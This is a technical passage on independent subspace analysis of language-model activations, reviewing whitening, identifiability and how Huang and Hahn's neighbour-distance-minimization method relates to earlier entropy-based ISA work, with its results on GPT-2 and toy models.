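The four possible values of h are the corners of a rhombus. A linear map recovers the flips exactly, since s₂ = 1.25 h₂ and s₁ = h₁ − 0.75 h₂. But the directions that read them out, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), are not perpendicular, so no rotation of h can give two independent coordinates.

PCA finds the diagonals of the rhombus. The coordinates along them are uncorrelated, but whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. Each coordinate has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the pair has 2 bits, so their mutual information is 1 bit. No other rotation gives lower mutual information, even though the true variables share none.

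Whitening removes the obstacle by multiplying the centred activations by a matrix K chosen so that the covariance of Kh is the identity. One such matrix is K = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance of h. In the example, whitening turns the rhombus into a square, whose sides are perpendicular.

Theis gives a general argument for why this works. Since the coordinates inside each block are a free choice, we can rescale the blocks so that the vector s of all the independent parts also has identity covariance. If the whitened activation is As, then

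I = Cov(As) = A Cov(s) Aᵀ = AAᵀ

so A is orthogonal. After whitening, we therefore lose nothing by searching only rotations. The only freedom left is the order of the blocks and, as *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* notes, rotations inside each of them.

Huang and Hahn's method rotates the activations without whitening them first. An invertible matrix M changes the entropy of the whole activation by log |det M|, which is zero for a rotation, so lowering the sum of the block entropies lowers the total correlation by the same amount. This advantage of rotations isn't a reason to prefer raw activations, because it holds equally well after whitening. The method's use of nearest neighbours to estimate entropy also has precedents in ISA.

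Searching only rotations of the raw activations assumes that the parts are independent and orthogonal in the model's coordinates. The toy models meet this assumption when training makes the groups orthogonal. In the run where each group was inactive 75% of the time, the groups were not quite orthogonal. An exact ISA could still separate them if their subspaces shared no direction, but a rotation of the raw activations could not separate them perfectly.

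If the blocks are both independent and orthogonal, no covariance links one block to another. Then, if all the principal components have different variances, each must lie entirely inside one block. PCA would already have found the right directions, and researchers would only need to group them by their dependence. This doesn't apply to the two circles, because their variances are all equal. In other cases, researchers could check whether each component lies inside one block, though nearly equal variances would make the check unreliable. Huang and Hahn compare their method with PCA, but they assign the components to blocks in order of variance, which doesn't test this.

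The same restriction to rotations can produce an answer on stretched Gaussian data even though the data do not determine one. If the variances along the principal axes all differ, these are the only orthogonal axes with independent coordinates, so a rotation search could settle on them, although oblique axes would describe the data equally well.

### Which inner product to use

Whitening amounts to choosing a different inner product, under which two directions v and w are perpendicular if vᵀΣ⁻¹w = 0. One reason to prefer the ordinary inner product vᵀw is that a model's layers read from the residual stream by taking inner products with their weights.

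But those weights can adapt to a change of coordinates. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes this argument for the last step of a language model, where the unembedding matrix U turns an activation z into scores for the next token. For any invertible G, replacing z with Gz and U with UG⁻¹ leaves every score unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the model's predictions whether two directions in z are "really" perpendicular. Earlier layers are less flexible, because most transformers divide each activation by a measure of its size before passing it to a layer. Rotations preserve length but most invertible maps do not, so the ordinary inner product has some special standing.

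Another candidate is the causal inner product, which Park and colleagues proposed so that concepts that can vary separately would be orthogonal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes it as whitening by the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. This covariance comes from the model's weights and can differ from the covariance of its activations, so whitening by it doesn't generally make independent blocks orthogonal. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) treats the causal and ordinary inner products as two options to try.

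The evidence on which choice is better is mixed. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested the causal inner product by using it to align representations across four language pairs in 17 models. Its directions gave no measurable improvement over a control with the same spectrum. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) found that whitening activations before training made the learned features more interpretable but made reconstruction modestly worse. Neither result shows whether a model's feature groups are orthogonal before whitening or only after it.

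Whitening also has a practical drawback. It scales up directions with very little variance until they count as much as any other, which amplifies any errors in estimating that variance.

### Where language models depart from the theorems

A language model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context has only finitely many possible activations, so their covariance is finite and no direction is exactly Gaussian. A nearly Gaussian direction is still a problem in practice, because the data then provide little evidence for one rotation over another.

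Real activations contain directions that are far from Gaussian. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) collected a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, whitened them, and looked for the rotation that made the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. The resulting directions were much more non-Gaussian than random ones, and more non-Gaussian than those of public sparse autoencoders. This rules out the worst case, in which every rotation is equally good, but it doesn't show that the activations split into independent parts.

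The search also had trouble with outlier tokens, whose activations are very large. On raw activations from GPT-2 Small, the algorithm met a strict convergence test in only 2 of 12 layers. Dividing each activation by its length raised this to 8, and loosening the test to accept layers where at least 95% of the components had settled raised it to 10. But dividing by length isn't linear. When one part of an activation is large, the division shrinks all the others, so parts that were independent before may not be afterwards.

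**Dependent groups.** Applied strictly, ISA merges the subspaces of dependent variables, such as the previous and current tokens. If enough variables are linked, the whole activation is one irreducible block. The theorem still holds, but the decomposition is useless. The natural fallback is to look for blocks that are as independent as possible. Theis warns that uniqueness then no longer holds, so the result can depend on the measure of dependence and on the algorithm.

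For single coordinates, full independence can be relaxed. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) uses cumulants, which are averages of products of several coordinates, corrected so that they vanish between independent variables. It shows that requiring the off-diagonal cumulants of a single order above two to be zero can be enough to fix the rotation, up to the order and sign of the coordinates. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) show that the weakest condition of this kind that keeps the components identifiable is pairwise mean independence, meaning that knowing one component doesn't change the average of another. In their simulations, requiring full independence sometimes made the estimates worse.

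This would help if two parts of an activation tended to grow and shrink together but were otherwise unrelated, since knowing the size of one would then not change the average of the other. It doesn't cover the previous and current tokens, because the average presence of "York" is higher after "New". *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) extends the cumulant approach to blocks but still assumes that the blocks are independent.

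**Noise.** Many weak features that belong to no large group could act like Gaussian noise spread over the whole space. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, its components in orthogonal blocks are independent, so those blocks remain independent, but blocks at an angle do not. In the rhombus example, noise of variance σ² in each coordinate of h would give the errors in the recovered values of s₁ and s₂ a covariance of −0.94σ². ISA would then return the whole plane as one irreducible block, although the directions of s₁ and s₂ may still be identifiable. *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources* (2022) gives conditions for identifying such directions in a noisy ICA model, including that no source is Gaussian.

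In the two-circle example, a hundred activations are plenty to tell whether two coordinates belong to the same circle. The covariance between their squares is −0.125 if they do and zero if they don't, and chance would typically shift the zero by only about 0.01. But we already knew which coordinates to compare. A search for the right rotation of Qwen2.5-1.5B's activation space has to set about 1.2 million free parameters, all from the same sample.

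Recovery can fail even on small problems. Theis mixed five blocks with dimensions 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 and tried to recover them from 10,000 samples. His algorithm split one of the two-dimensional blocks into two coordinates, and the result was sensitive to the threshold below which a dependence was treated as zero. With 100,000 samples in five dimensions, including two Gaussian coordinates, the algorithm succeeded in 99 of 100 runs.

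The choice of statistic also matters. In *Independent Subspace Analysis Using Three Scatter Matrices*, Nordhausen and Oja (2011) mixed an exponential variable with two planes whose data points traced the Greek letters µ and Λ. The principal components of 1,000 samples showed no clear structure. A method based on ordinary covariances and fourth moments separated the variable and the two letters poorly, while one based on more robust measures of spread did much better. They advise trying several combinations of statistics, since they think none is best for every distribution. A researcher studying a language model could do this, but would have no known subspaces to check the results against.

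When independent parts outnumber the dimensions, no linear map can separate them all. Suppose three independent, non-Gaussian variables lie along three different directions in a plane. Any two coordinates for the plane share at least one variable. By the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable they share is Gaussian. The plane is therefore irreducible, and ISA returns it as one block.

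The three directions are nevertheless identifiable. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) shows that the directions of non-Gaussian sources are unique, up to order and scale, if the sources are independent and no two directions lie along the same line. This holds even when there are more sources than dimensions. But features in the same group are mutually exclusive rather than independent, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

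*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes sparsity instead of independence, meaning that every activation is a combination of at most K features from a larger dictionary. It concludes that such a dictionary is essentially unique if the inputs are varied enough. The data could then determine the individual feature directions even when the groups are dependent or too numerous for an orthogonal partition, but one would still have to work out which features belong together.

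## Nearest-neighbour distance as a measure of dependence

Even when the data determine the subspaces, we still need a way to find them. A search needs a score that we can compute from a sample for any proposed partition, and that is lowest for the right one. Huang and Hahn's neighbor distance minimization (NDM) uses the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour. It rotates the activations with R, cuts them into blocks, and finds every point's nearest neighbour separately within each block. The score is the average distance in each block, added up over the blocks:

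L(R) = Σₛ (1/N) Σₙ εₛ(n)

N is the number of activations, and εₛ(n) is the distance from activation n to its nearest neighbour in block s. An activation can have different nearest neighbours in different blocks.

### Lines and planes

Huang and Hahn illustrate the idea with three exclusive features in the xy plane and two along the z axis, as in the earlier five-feature example. Suppose every activation has exactly one active feature from each group, with its strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The activations then fill three upright rectangles that meet along the z axis, like the blades of a revolving door.

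The right partition is (xy, z). The xy block shows the blades from above, so its points lie on three line segments. The points in the z block lie on a single segment from −1 to 1. The partition (xz, y) shows the blades from the side instead, and the points in the xz block fill a rectangle.

Points on a line have much closer neighbours than the same number of points spread over a square. With n uniform points on a unit interval, about 2rn of them lie within a small distance r of a given point. In a unit square, the number is about πr²n. The average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 1/(2n) on the interval and 1/(2√n) in the square. For 10,000 points, these distances are 0.00005 and 0.005, a hundredfold difference.

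The same formulas give approximate scores for 10,000 activations in the five-feature example:

| Partition | Average distance in the plane | Average distance on the line | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (xy, z) | 0.00015 | 0.00010 | 0.00025 |
| (xy, z), tilted by 1 degree about the x axis | 0.0013 | 0.00010 | 0.0014 |
| (xz, y) | 0.0082 | 0.00009 | 0.0083 |

The wrong partition scores 33 times as high as the right one. Even a tilt of one degree multiplies the score by more than five, because it spreads each segment into a thin strip. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two-dimensional block.

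The contrast is weaker in blocks with many dimensions. *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* (Pál, Póczos and Szepesvári, 2010) proves that for n uniform points in a k-dimensional cube, the average nearest-neighbour distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k). In 32 dimensions, a million times as many points would shrink it by only about a third. If activations spread smoothly through a large block, a slightly wrong rotation would hardly change the distances.

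Feature groups avoid this problem, at least in the ideal case, because their activations lie on lines however many dimensions the lines span. If a group has 50,000 equally common features, about the size of a vocabulary, a million activations put 20 points on each line. But a block that mixes two such groups has 2.5 billion possible pairs of features, so two activations would almost never share a pair.

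### From distance to independence

Huang and Hahn also offer a justification that doesn't depend on feature groups. They argue that shrinking the distances makes the blocks more independent, because neighbour distance reflects entropy.

For a continuous variable X with density p, the relevant quantity is the differential entropy, H(X) = −E[log p(X)]. It is high when the data are spread out and low when they are concentrated, and unlike the entropy of a discrete variable, it can be negative. Let Y₁, …, Y_S be the blocks of the rotated activation Rh. Since a rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged, the total correlation of the blocks is

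C = H(Y₁) + … + H(Y_S) − H(h)

Only the block entropies depend on R, so minimizing their sum minimizes the total correlation. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* reduces the ISA problem to minimizing the same sum.

We still have to estimate those entropies from a sample. Kozachenko and Leonenko published a way to do this from nearest-neighbour distances in 1987. Faivishevsky and Goldberger, in *ICA based on a Smooth Estimation of the Differential Entropy*, derive it by drawing a ball around each point that just reaches its nearest neighbour. In a block of dimension dₛ, a ball of radius ε has volume cε^dₛ, where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the density p is nearly constant inside the ball, the probability q of landing in it is about

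q ≈ p c ε^dₛ

We don't know p, but we do know the average of log q. Whatever the density, it equals ψ(1) − ψ(N), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large N. Taking logarithms, solving for −log p and averaging over all the points gives

Ĥ(Yₛ) = (dₛ/N) Σₙ log εₛ(n) + log c + ψ(N) − ψ(1)

The sum needs the factor dₛ in front because doubling every coordinate in the block raises the entropy by dₛ log 2 but the average log distance by only log 2. Pál and colleagues give the same factor in their account of earlier estimators. Huang and Hahn omit it from the formula in their appendix, where the estimate is the average log distance plus a constant.

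Omitting the factor makes no difference when all blocks have the same dimension, because it then multiplies the whole sum. But it matters when the dimensions differ, as in NDM's partition of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which includes one block of 256 dimensions and another of 64. A 1% change in distance alters the entropy of the larger block four times as much as that of the smaller one.

### Plain distances are not entropies

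NDM also drops the logarithm. Huang and Hahn describe the link to total correlation as heuristic, and report that taking the logarithm or the square of the distance didn't improve the results.

Without the logarithm, the average distance in a block estimates something else. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α(X) = (1/(1 − α)) log ∫ p(x)^α dx

and it approaches the ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. The results of Pál and colleagues imply that for large N, the average nearest-neighbour distance in a block of two or more dimensions is about

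γ N^(−1/dₛ) exp(H_α(Yₛ)/dₛ), with α = 1 − 1/dₛ

where γ depends only on dₛ. The order is 1/2 for a two-dimensional block and 0.97 for a block of 32, which is close to ordinary entropy.

Lowering the average distance in a single block therefore lowers an entropy of that block. However, the sum of the blocks' Rényi entropies minus the joint Rényi entropy is not a measure of dependence. Suppose two yes-or-no variables are each true 10% of the time and both true 3% of the time. They are dependent, since independent variables would both be true 1% of the time. With α = 1/2, this difference is −0.017, which is lower than the zero it gives for independent variables.

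The exponential creates a larger problem, because blocks with a wide spread dominate the score. For example, two blocks of 32 dimensions might have average distances of 10 and 0.1. A rotation that shortens the first to 9.8 and lengthens the second to 0.2 lowers the NDM score from 10.1 to 10. But if all the distances within each block change in proportion, the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimate of the first block's entropy falls by 0.6 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms) and that of the second rises by 22. The total correlation therefore rises by more than 21 nats, although the score has improved.

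This can bias the search even when every candidate partition is equally good. Take four independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviations of 10, 10, 1 and 1. The total correlation is zero however we pair them into two planes. The average nearest-neighbour distance in each plane is proportional to the square root of the product of its two standard deviations. Pairing wide with wide and narrow with narrow therefore gives a score proportional to 10 + 1 = 11, while pairing each wide coordinate with a narrow one gives 2√10, or about 6.3.

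Now suppose the two wide coordinates depend on each other, as do the two narrow ones, while each coordinate is still individually Gaussian. The correct partition pairs wide with wide, but it would score worse than the mixed partition unless the dependence shortened the distances within both planes by at least 43%. Whitening the activations first would remove this bias by giving every direction the same variance.

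### Points that lie exactly on lines

The entropy argument also fails on the toy data, where the geometric argument works best. Points on three line segments have no density in the plane, so the differential entropy of the xy block is minus infinity. For the five-feature example, the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimate is about −7.8 with 10,000 activations and −12.4 with a million, and it keeps falling as the sample grows. The activations lie on flat blades in three-dimensional space, so the joint entropy is also minus infinity. The formula for total correlation is then undefined, because it subtracts one infinity from another.

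We can avoid the subtraction by defining dependence as the divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the block distributions. In the five-feature example, this divergence is zero for the right partition and infinite for every other split into a plane and a line, even one tilted by a thousandth of a degree. It identifies the right partition but doesn't show which of two wrong ones is closer. Plain distance does, since the score rises from 0.00025 to 0.0014 with a tilt of one degree and to 0.0083 for (xz, y). Plain distance is therefore more useful for a search that improves R in small steps.

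Real activations probably lie near thin sets rather than exactly on them. If we add Gaussian noise of small size σ in every direction, all the entropies become finite and the derivation holds again. In the right partition, the log σ terms of the xy block and the joint entropy cancel. In (xz, y), the total correlation grows by about 1.5 nats each time σ shrinks tenfold. The entropy and geometric arguments then lead to the same partition.

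The logarithm has another drawback with finite samples. For any two activations, some rotation puts their whole difference into one block, so they coincide in every other block. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single coincidence can give a wrong partition the best possible score. With plain distances, the same coincidence only adds zeros to an average.

Learned-Miller and Fisher (2003), in *ICA Using Spacings Estimates of Entropy*, describe this problem for one-dimensional components. They reduced it by replacing each data point with, typically, 30 copies with a little random noise added, and by measuring gaps between points several places apart in sorted order rather than between immediate neighbours. Huang and Hahn don't explain why the logarithm failed to help, but such coincidences could be part of the reason.

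In the toy experiments, they compared each activation with only three others and found that such a small number was crucial, though they were unsure why. This is harder to fit with entropy estimation, which assumes that the density is constant within the nearest-neighbour distance of each activation. The nearest of three random points is usually far away, so this assumption is unlikely to hold.

Silent groups may be part of the explanation. In the main toy model, each group is silent a quarter of the time, and all activations in which a group is silent coincide in that group's subspace. With three candidate neighbours, an activation therefore has a neighbour at distance zero in a correct block about 14% of the time. In a block that mixes the two groups, this happens only about 1% of the time, because both groups must be silent at once. The correct partition thus has an advantage that does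 not depend on close neighbours along the lines.

Minimizing plain distance is therefore a heuristic for minimizing dependence. Whether it works on a given model is an empirical question, but for GPT-2, Huang and Hahn found with a separate estimator that the mutual information between subspaces fell considerably during training.

### Earlier searches based on entropy

Statisticians were rotating data to minimize estimated entropies long before NDM. Learned-Miller and Fisher whitened the data and searched for the rotation with the smallest sum of one-dimensional entropies. They estimated each entropy from the gaps between sorted values, typically values √N places apart. To avoid local minima, they searched exhaustively over angles instead of following a gradient, and they tested the method in up to 16 dimensions.

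Two years later, *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances* (Póczos and Lőrincz, 2005) extended the approach to blocks. It estimated multidimensional entropies from the distances among each point's k nearest neighbours and tested two versions of the algorithm in simulations. This is the closest precedent for NDM because both methods use distances between neighbours to look for independent subspaces.

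Póczos and Lőrincz also published *Independent Subspace Analysis Using Geodesic Spanning Trees* (2005). A spanning tree links all the points of a sample without forming loops, and the shortest such tree gets longer as the points spread out. *Efficient estimation of divergence-based sensitivity indices with Gaussian process surrogates* (2019) describes how Hero and Michel raised the length of each link in this tree to a power γ and used the sum to estimate the Rényi entropy of order (d − γ)/d. When γ is 1, the order is 1 − 1/d, the same as for plain nearest-neighbour distances.

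Gradient methods need a smoother score, because a point's nearest neighbour can change abruptly as the data rotate. Faivishevsky and Goldberger replaced the nearest neighbour with an average over all possible neighbours, in effect averaging the log distance between every pair of points. Their entropy estimates had about twice the mean squared error of estimates from the tenth-nearest neighbour, but varied slightly less from sample to sample. They argued that for optimization, it matters more that a score rises and falls with the entropy than that it matches the entropy's value. The same argument could support NDM, though the Gaussian example shows that its score doesn't always rise and fall with the total. On ICA problems with two and four components and 1,000 samples, Faivishevsky and Goldberger's method recovered the rotation slightly more accurately on average than the methods they compared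 it with.

Pál and colleagues later found errors in the consistency proofs of several earlier papers on nearest-neighbour estimates, including Kozachenko and Leonenko's, and proved that their own Rényi estimator converges to the true value when the data have a density and bounded support. They also tested their mutual information estimator on ISA, using 2,000 samples of six independent three-dimensional sources mixed in 18 dimensions. They ran an ordinary ICA algorithm and then grouped the resulting components by their mutual information, which avoided a search over all rotations.

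This recovered all six subspaces. The sources were points on wireframe shapes, which have no density in three dimensions, so the method worked on data that the convergence theorems don't cover. That is encouraging for feature groups, whose activations also lie on lines, but a language model's activation space has about a hundred times as many dimensions. *Nonparametric Divergence Estimators for Independent Subspace Analysis* (Póczos, Szabó and Schneider, 2011) continued this work by estimating the divergence between two samples without first estimating their densities.

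Huang and Hahn cite Kozachenko and Leonenko for the entropy estimate and another paper for their mutual information estimator, but no work on ICA or ISA. They present it as somewhat surprising that minimizing neighbour distances finds meaningful subspaces. For independent sources, the ISA literature had already given a reason to expect this and small-scale evidence for it. What Huang and Hahn add is the use of the plain distance, the application to language models, and a procedure for choosing the block sizes during training. Szabó and Lőrincz (2007) noted in *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’* that earlier ISA procedures assumed these sizes were known. They removed this assumption by running ICA first and then grouping the dependent components.

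## Learning the rotation and the subspace sizes

To find the partition with the lowest score, NDM has to learn the rotation R and the list of block sizes. R can change in small steps, so gradient descent works. The block sizes can change only by whole dimensions, so Huang and Hahn use a separate procedure for them.

### One training step

NDM starts with R equal to the identity matrix and with many small blocks of equal size. For GPT-2 Small, there were 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. Each training step has three parts:

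1. Take a batch of 128 activations from a large store, rotate them with R, and cut them into blocks.
2. Rotate a much larger set of candidate activations in the same way, and find the nearest candidate to each batch activation, separately in every block.
3. Compute the distances to those nearest neighbours again, average them, and adjust R along the gradient to make the average smaller.

The largest search used 409,600 candidates, which required about 52 million distances per block at every step. Tracking gradients through all of them would take a huge amount of memory, so the second part runs without gradients. The third part uses only 128 distances per block.

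This shortcut gives the exact gradient as long as each nearest neighbour stays the same, because the other distances don't affect the minimum. But the gradient contains no information about a candidate that is slightly further away now and would become the nearest after a larger rotation. Huang and Hahn say that this and the orthogonality constraint make the optimization unusual and in need of more study.

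An ordinary gradient step breaks the constraint RᵀR = I because it changes each entry of R separately. To avoid this, we can compute R from numbers that are free to take any value. One standard way is R = exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A. In two dimensions, such an A contains one free number θ, and exp(A) is the rotation by θ. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, it contains 294,528 free numbers.

Huang and Hahn also tried cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two activations. It did no better than Euclidean distance in most tests and worse in some. With cosine distance, they had to weight each block by its dimension, because training otherwise improved mainly the small blocks. The entropy estimate in the previous section calls for the same weights, but NDM omits them when it uses Euclidean distance.

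### Merging dependent blocks

After an initial period with fixed sizes, NDM estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks at regular intervals. It uses the KSG estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004. For each activation, the estimator finds the distance to the kth nearest neighbour in the two blocks A and B taken together, where the distance between two activations is the larger of their distances in A and in B. It then counts how many activations lie within that distance in A alone (n_A) and in B alone (n_B). If A and B are independent, most activations that are close in A are far apart in B, so the counts are much larger than k. If each block determines the other, nearly the same activations are close in both, and the counts stay near k. The estimate is

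Î(A; B) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_B + 1)]

where ψ is again the digamma function and the average runs over all N activations.

The estimator applies the same distance to both blocks, so it works badly if one block has a much wider spread than the other. Huang and Hahn therefore rescale every block to a total variance of 1 before estimating, which doesn't change the true mutual information. They don't rescale the blocks when they train R, although differences in spread can bias that step too.

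Next, NDM divides each estimate by the combined dimension of the two blocks, which is a very rough stand-in for entropy. The mutual information of two discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either. If the result is above a threshold τ, the pair is eligible to merge. NDM goes through the eligible pairs from the most dependent down, skips any pair that shares a block with one already chosen, and merges at most S/8 pairs, where S is the current number of blocks. Merging doesn't change the values in R, but the neighbour search afterwards runs in the joint block. Training ends when no pair is above the threshold.

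Dividing by dimension makes it harder for large blocks to merge. With a threshold of 0.04, two 32-dimensional blocks merge if their estimated mutual information exceeds 2.56 nats, but two 128-dimensional blocks need more than 10.24. The KSG formula can't give a value much above log N, which reaches 10.24 at about 28,000 samples. With far fewer samples, the larger pair could never merge, even if each block completely determined the other. Blocks with a small dependency can also stay separate. A yes-or-no variable has at most 0.69 nats of entropy, so two 32-dimensional blocks could both contain a copy of it and not merge.

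NDM compares blocks only in pairs. The coin flips x, y and xy are independent in pairs but not jointly, and three blocks related in this way would never merge. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, give a formula that would catch such cases:

I(Y₁, …, Y_M) = I(Y₁; (Y₂, …, Y_M)) + I(Y₂; (Y₃, …, Y_M)) + … + I(Y_{M−1}; Y_M)

Every term on the right involves only two variables, but one variable in the first term covers nearly the whole space, and estimates are least reliable for variables that large. In their experience, testing pairs is a good approximation in many situations.

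### Recovery in the toy models

In the toy models, we know W, so we can check a partition by looking at RW. Huang and Hahn started with blocks of two dimensions and used the same settings for every toy model. They kept the sizes fixed for the first 60,000 steps and then tested for merges every 3,000 steps.

The main toy model has two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions. By the end of the first phase, each of the six blocks depended on only one group. Merging then produced two blocks of six dimensions, one for each group.

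A block size of two works here only because each five-dimensional group can take one of the two unused dimensions and fill three blocks. If both unused dimensions had been in the same block, the two groups would have had to share the other five blocks, and one of those blocks would have contained dimensions from both.

A second model has four groups, two with 5 features and two with 15, also in 12 dimensions. At the start, the third block mixed all four groups. After 3,000 steps it contained two, and later only one. When merging began, the normalized mutual information was 0.55 between the first and fifth blocks, 0.49 between the second and sixth, and below 0.03 for every other pair. The threshold was 0.04, but any value between 0.03 and 0.49 would have selected the same two pairs. Merging them produced the correct four subspaces.

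In the larger models, with 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64, the final partitions were close to the truth, but some blocks still mixed groups and some sizes were wrong. Huang and Hahn generally attribute these errors to the rotation rather than to the mutual information estimates, which usually worked well.

**Local minima.** R often got stuck with one block still drawing on two groups. Longer training and different optimizer settings didn't seem to help. Szabó and colleagues reported in 2007 that gradient searches over orthogonal matrices can get stuck in poor local minima.

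As a remedy, Huang and Hahn randomly re-mix two bad blocks every 3,000 steps during the first phase. The first is the block with the largest average neighbour distance. They choose the second at random, with probability proportional to its mutual information with the first block times its own average distance. Suppose three candidates have mutual information of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 and average distances of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.005. The products are 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0005, so the probabilities are 80%, 16% and 4%. They then multiply the two blocks' rows of R by a random orthogonal matrix. This keeps R orthogonal and leaves the other blocks unchanged, and training continues from a new starting point.

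Re-mixing led to lower distances and cleaner blocks, but it became less effective as the number of features and dimensions grew. It didn't help in preliminary tests on language models, so the main language model experiments don't use it. This is worrying, because GPT-2 Small has 12 times as many dimensions as the largest toy model, and the toy results already got worse from 12 to 64 dimensions.

It's strange that NDM needed such a small search in the toy models, with only four activations including the point itself, because a larger search distinguishes clean blocks from mixed ones more clearly. In the main toy model, the average distance in a search of four activations was 0.212 when some blocks were still mixed and 0.194 when all were clean, a drop of 8%. In a search of 1,024, it fell from 0.011 to 0.004, or 64%. In the model with four groups, the drops were 5% with the small search and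 75% with the large one. Huang and Hahn used the larger search to choose which blocks to re-mix, but not for training.

The silent groups from the previous section may be part of the reason. Another may be that distances to far-away points change more smoothly as R turns. With many candidates, each activation has a close neighbour under almost any rotation, and the gradient reflects only the small differences between nearby points. With three candidates, the distances depend more on the overall shape of the data. Faivishevsky and Goldberger averaged over all pairs of points for a similar reason.

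Whatever the explanation, it doesn't apply to GPT-2, where larger searches generally gave better partitions, up to the maximum of 409,600 candidates. The toy experiments are therefore good evidence that minimizing neighbour distance can separate feature groups, but weaker evidence that the procedure used on language models finds the minimum.

### How many subspaces GPT-2 has

Huang and Hahn trained partitions for four layers of GPT-2 Small using four merging thresholds, three search sizes and two merging intervals (the number of steps between merges), which gives 24 partitions for each threshold.

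| Merging threshold | Mutual information needed to merge two 32-dimensional blocks | Subspaces per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.28 nats | 5 to 9 |
| 0.03 | 1.92 nats | 7 to 11 |
| 0.04 | 2.56 nats | 10 to 14 |
| 0.05 | 3.20 nats | 10 to 19 |

In the toy model with four groups, a sixteenfold range of thresholds would have given the same answer. In GPT-2, the number of subspaces rises with the threshold, so there's no sign of a clear gap between dependent and independent blocks. We would expect this if most variables in text depend on each other to some degree. The number of subspaces then partly reflects how much dependence we choose to tolerate.

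Some of the subspace counts also seem to come from the training schedule. With a threshold of 0.02 and 8,000 steps between merges, all four layers ended up with nine subspaces at every search size. Merging could start at step 24,000 and training ended by step 100,000, which left time for ten rounds, the last at step 96,000. If every round merges as many pairs as the S/8 rule allows, the number of blocks goes from 24 to 21, 19, 17, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10 and finally 9. Training therefore probably ended while there were still dependent pairs to merge. With 4,000 steps between merges, there was time for more rounds, and the count fell as low as five.

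Huang and Hahn chose a threshold of 0.04, along with the largest search and the longer merging interval, because this combination did best on intervention tests built from computations that other researchers had already identified in GPT-2. So the rotation is unsupervised, but the choice of block sizes used some outside knowledge.

No single threshold suits every model. The chosen threshold was 0.02 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with starting blocks of 64 dimensions, and 0.01 for Gemma-2-2B, with starting blocks of 72. Multiplied by the combined dimension of two starting blocks, the thresholds for GPT-2 and Qwen both equal 2.56 nats. This may be a coincidence, but dividing by the dimension was supposed to make blocks of different sizes comparable, and here the thresholds agree only without that division.

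The chosen settings gave between 11 and 13 subspaces per layer. Layer 9, for example, has one subspace with 128 dimensions, two with 96, four with 64 and six with 32. Every size is a multiple of 32 because NDM starts with blocks of 32 dimensions and can only merge them. A variable that needs just a few dimensions, such as the day of the week, therefore has to share a block with something else. Huang and Hahn think models very likely have such variables, and they give sentiment as an example.

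Smaller starting blocks would help, but they make the search harder. With blocks of two dimensions, GPT-2 would start with 384 blocks and 73,536 pairs to test, compared with 24 blocks and 276 pairs. NDM also can't undo a merge, even if the two blocks looked dependent only because R was still far from its final value. This may be why longer merging intervals generally gave better results.

### Splitting and adversarial training

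Huang and Hahn also tried working in the opposite direction, starting with the whole space and splitting it into two blocks. For a space of 100 dimensions, they would train one rotation for a split into 25 and 75 dimensions, another for 50 and 50, and a third for 75 and 25. They kept the split with the lowest normalized mutual information and repeated the process inside each block. A block stayed whole if none of its splits fell below the threshold.

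Splitting allows more flexible subspace sizes than merging and produces a tree. For example, one could first separate the current token from the position, and then divide the token's subspace into the plain token and the facts that the model has retrieved about it, which depend on each other more than the token and position do. But each split requires training several rotations and discarding all but one. In preliminary tests, splitting took longer than merging and didn't give better results. One run on layer 9 of GPT-2 produced 12 subspaces with between 12 and 162 dimensions. The largest was the most important for GPT-2's ability to compare years. The corresponding subspace from merging had only 64 dimensions, so splitting had isolated this information less precisely.

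These tests also showed how much the starting point matters. Splitting the space into 25 and 75 dimensions gave quite different results from splitting it into 75 and 25, even though the order of the blocks is arbitrary. The results differ because training starts from the model's own coordinates, which aren't interchangeable. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, cutting the original coordinates into blocks produces many fairly independent subspaces even without training. Starting from the identity matrix may therefore help NDM, but it also makes the result depend on those coordinates as well as on the shape of the data.

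Two other variants replace neighbour distances with neural networks. The first uses a formula for mutual information that Belghazi and colleagues turned into an estimator in 2018:

I(X; Z) = max over T of ( E[T(x, z)] − log E′[exp T(x, z)] )

T is a network that takes a point from each block and returns a number. The first average, E, uses pairs from the same activation, and the second, E′, uses pairs from two unrelated activations. If the blocks are dependent, T can learn to give matching pairs higher values. Huang and Hahn trained T to raise the mutual information estimate and R to lower it. When they measured the mutual information between the blocks with the KSG estimator, it hadn't fallen significantly. A general weakness of this kind of training is that the estimate can fall because R has turned to a position where T performs badly, even if the blocks are as dependent as before.

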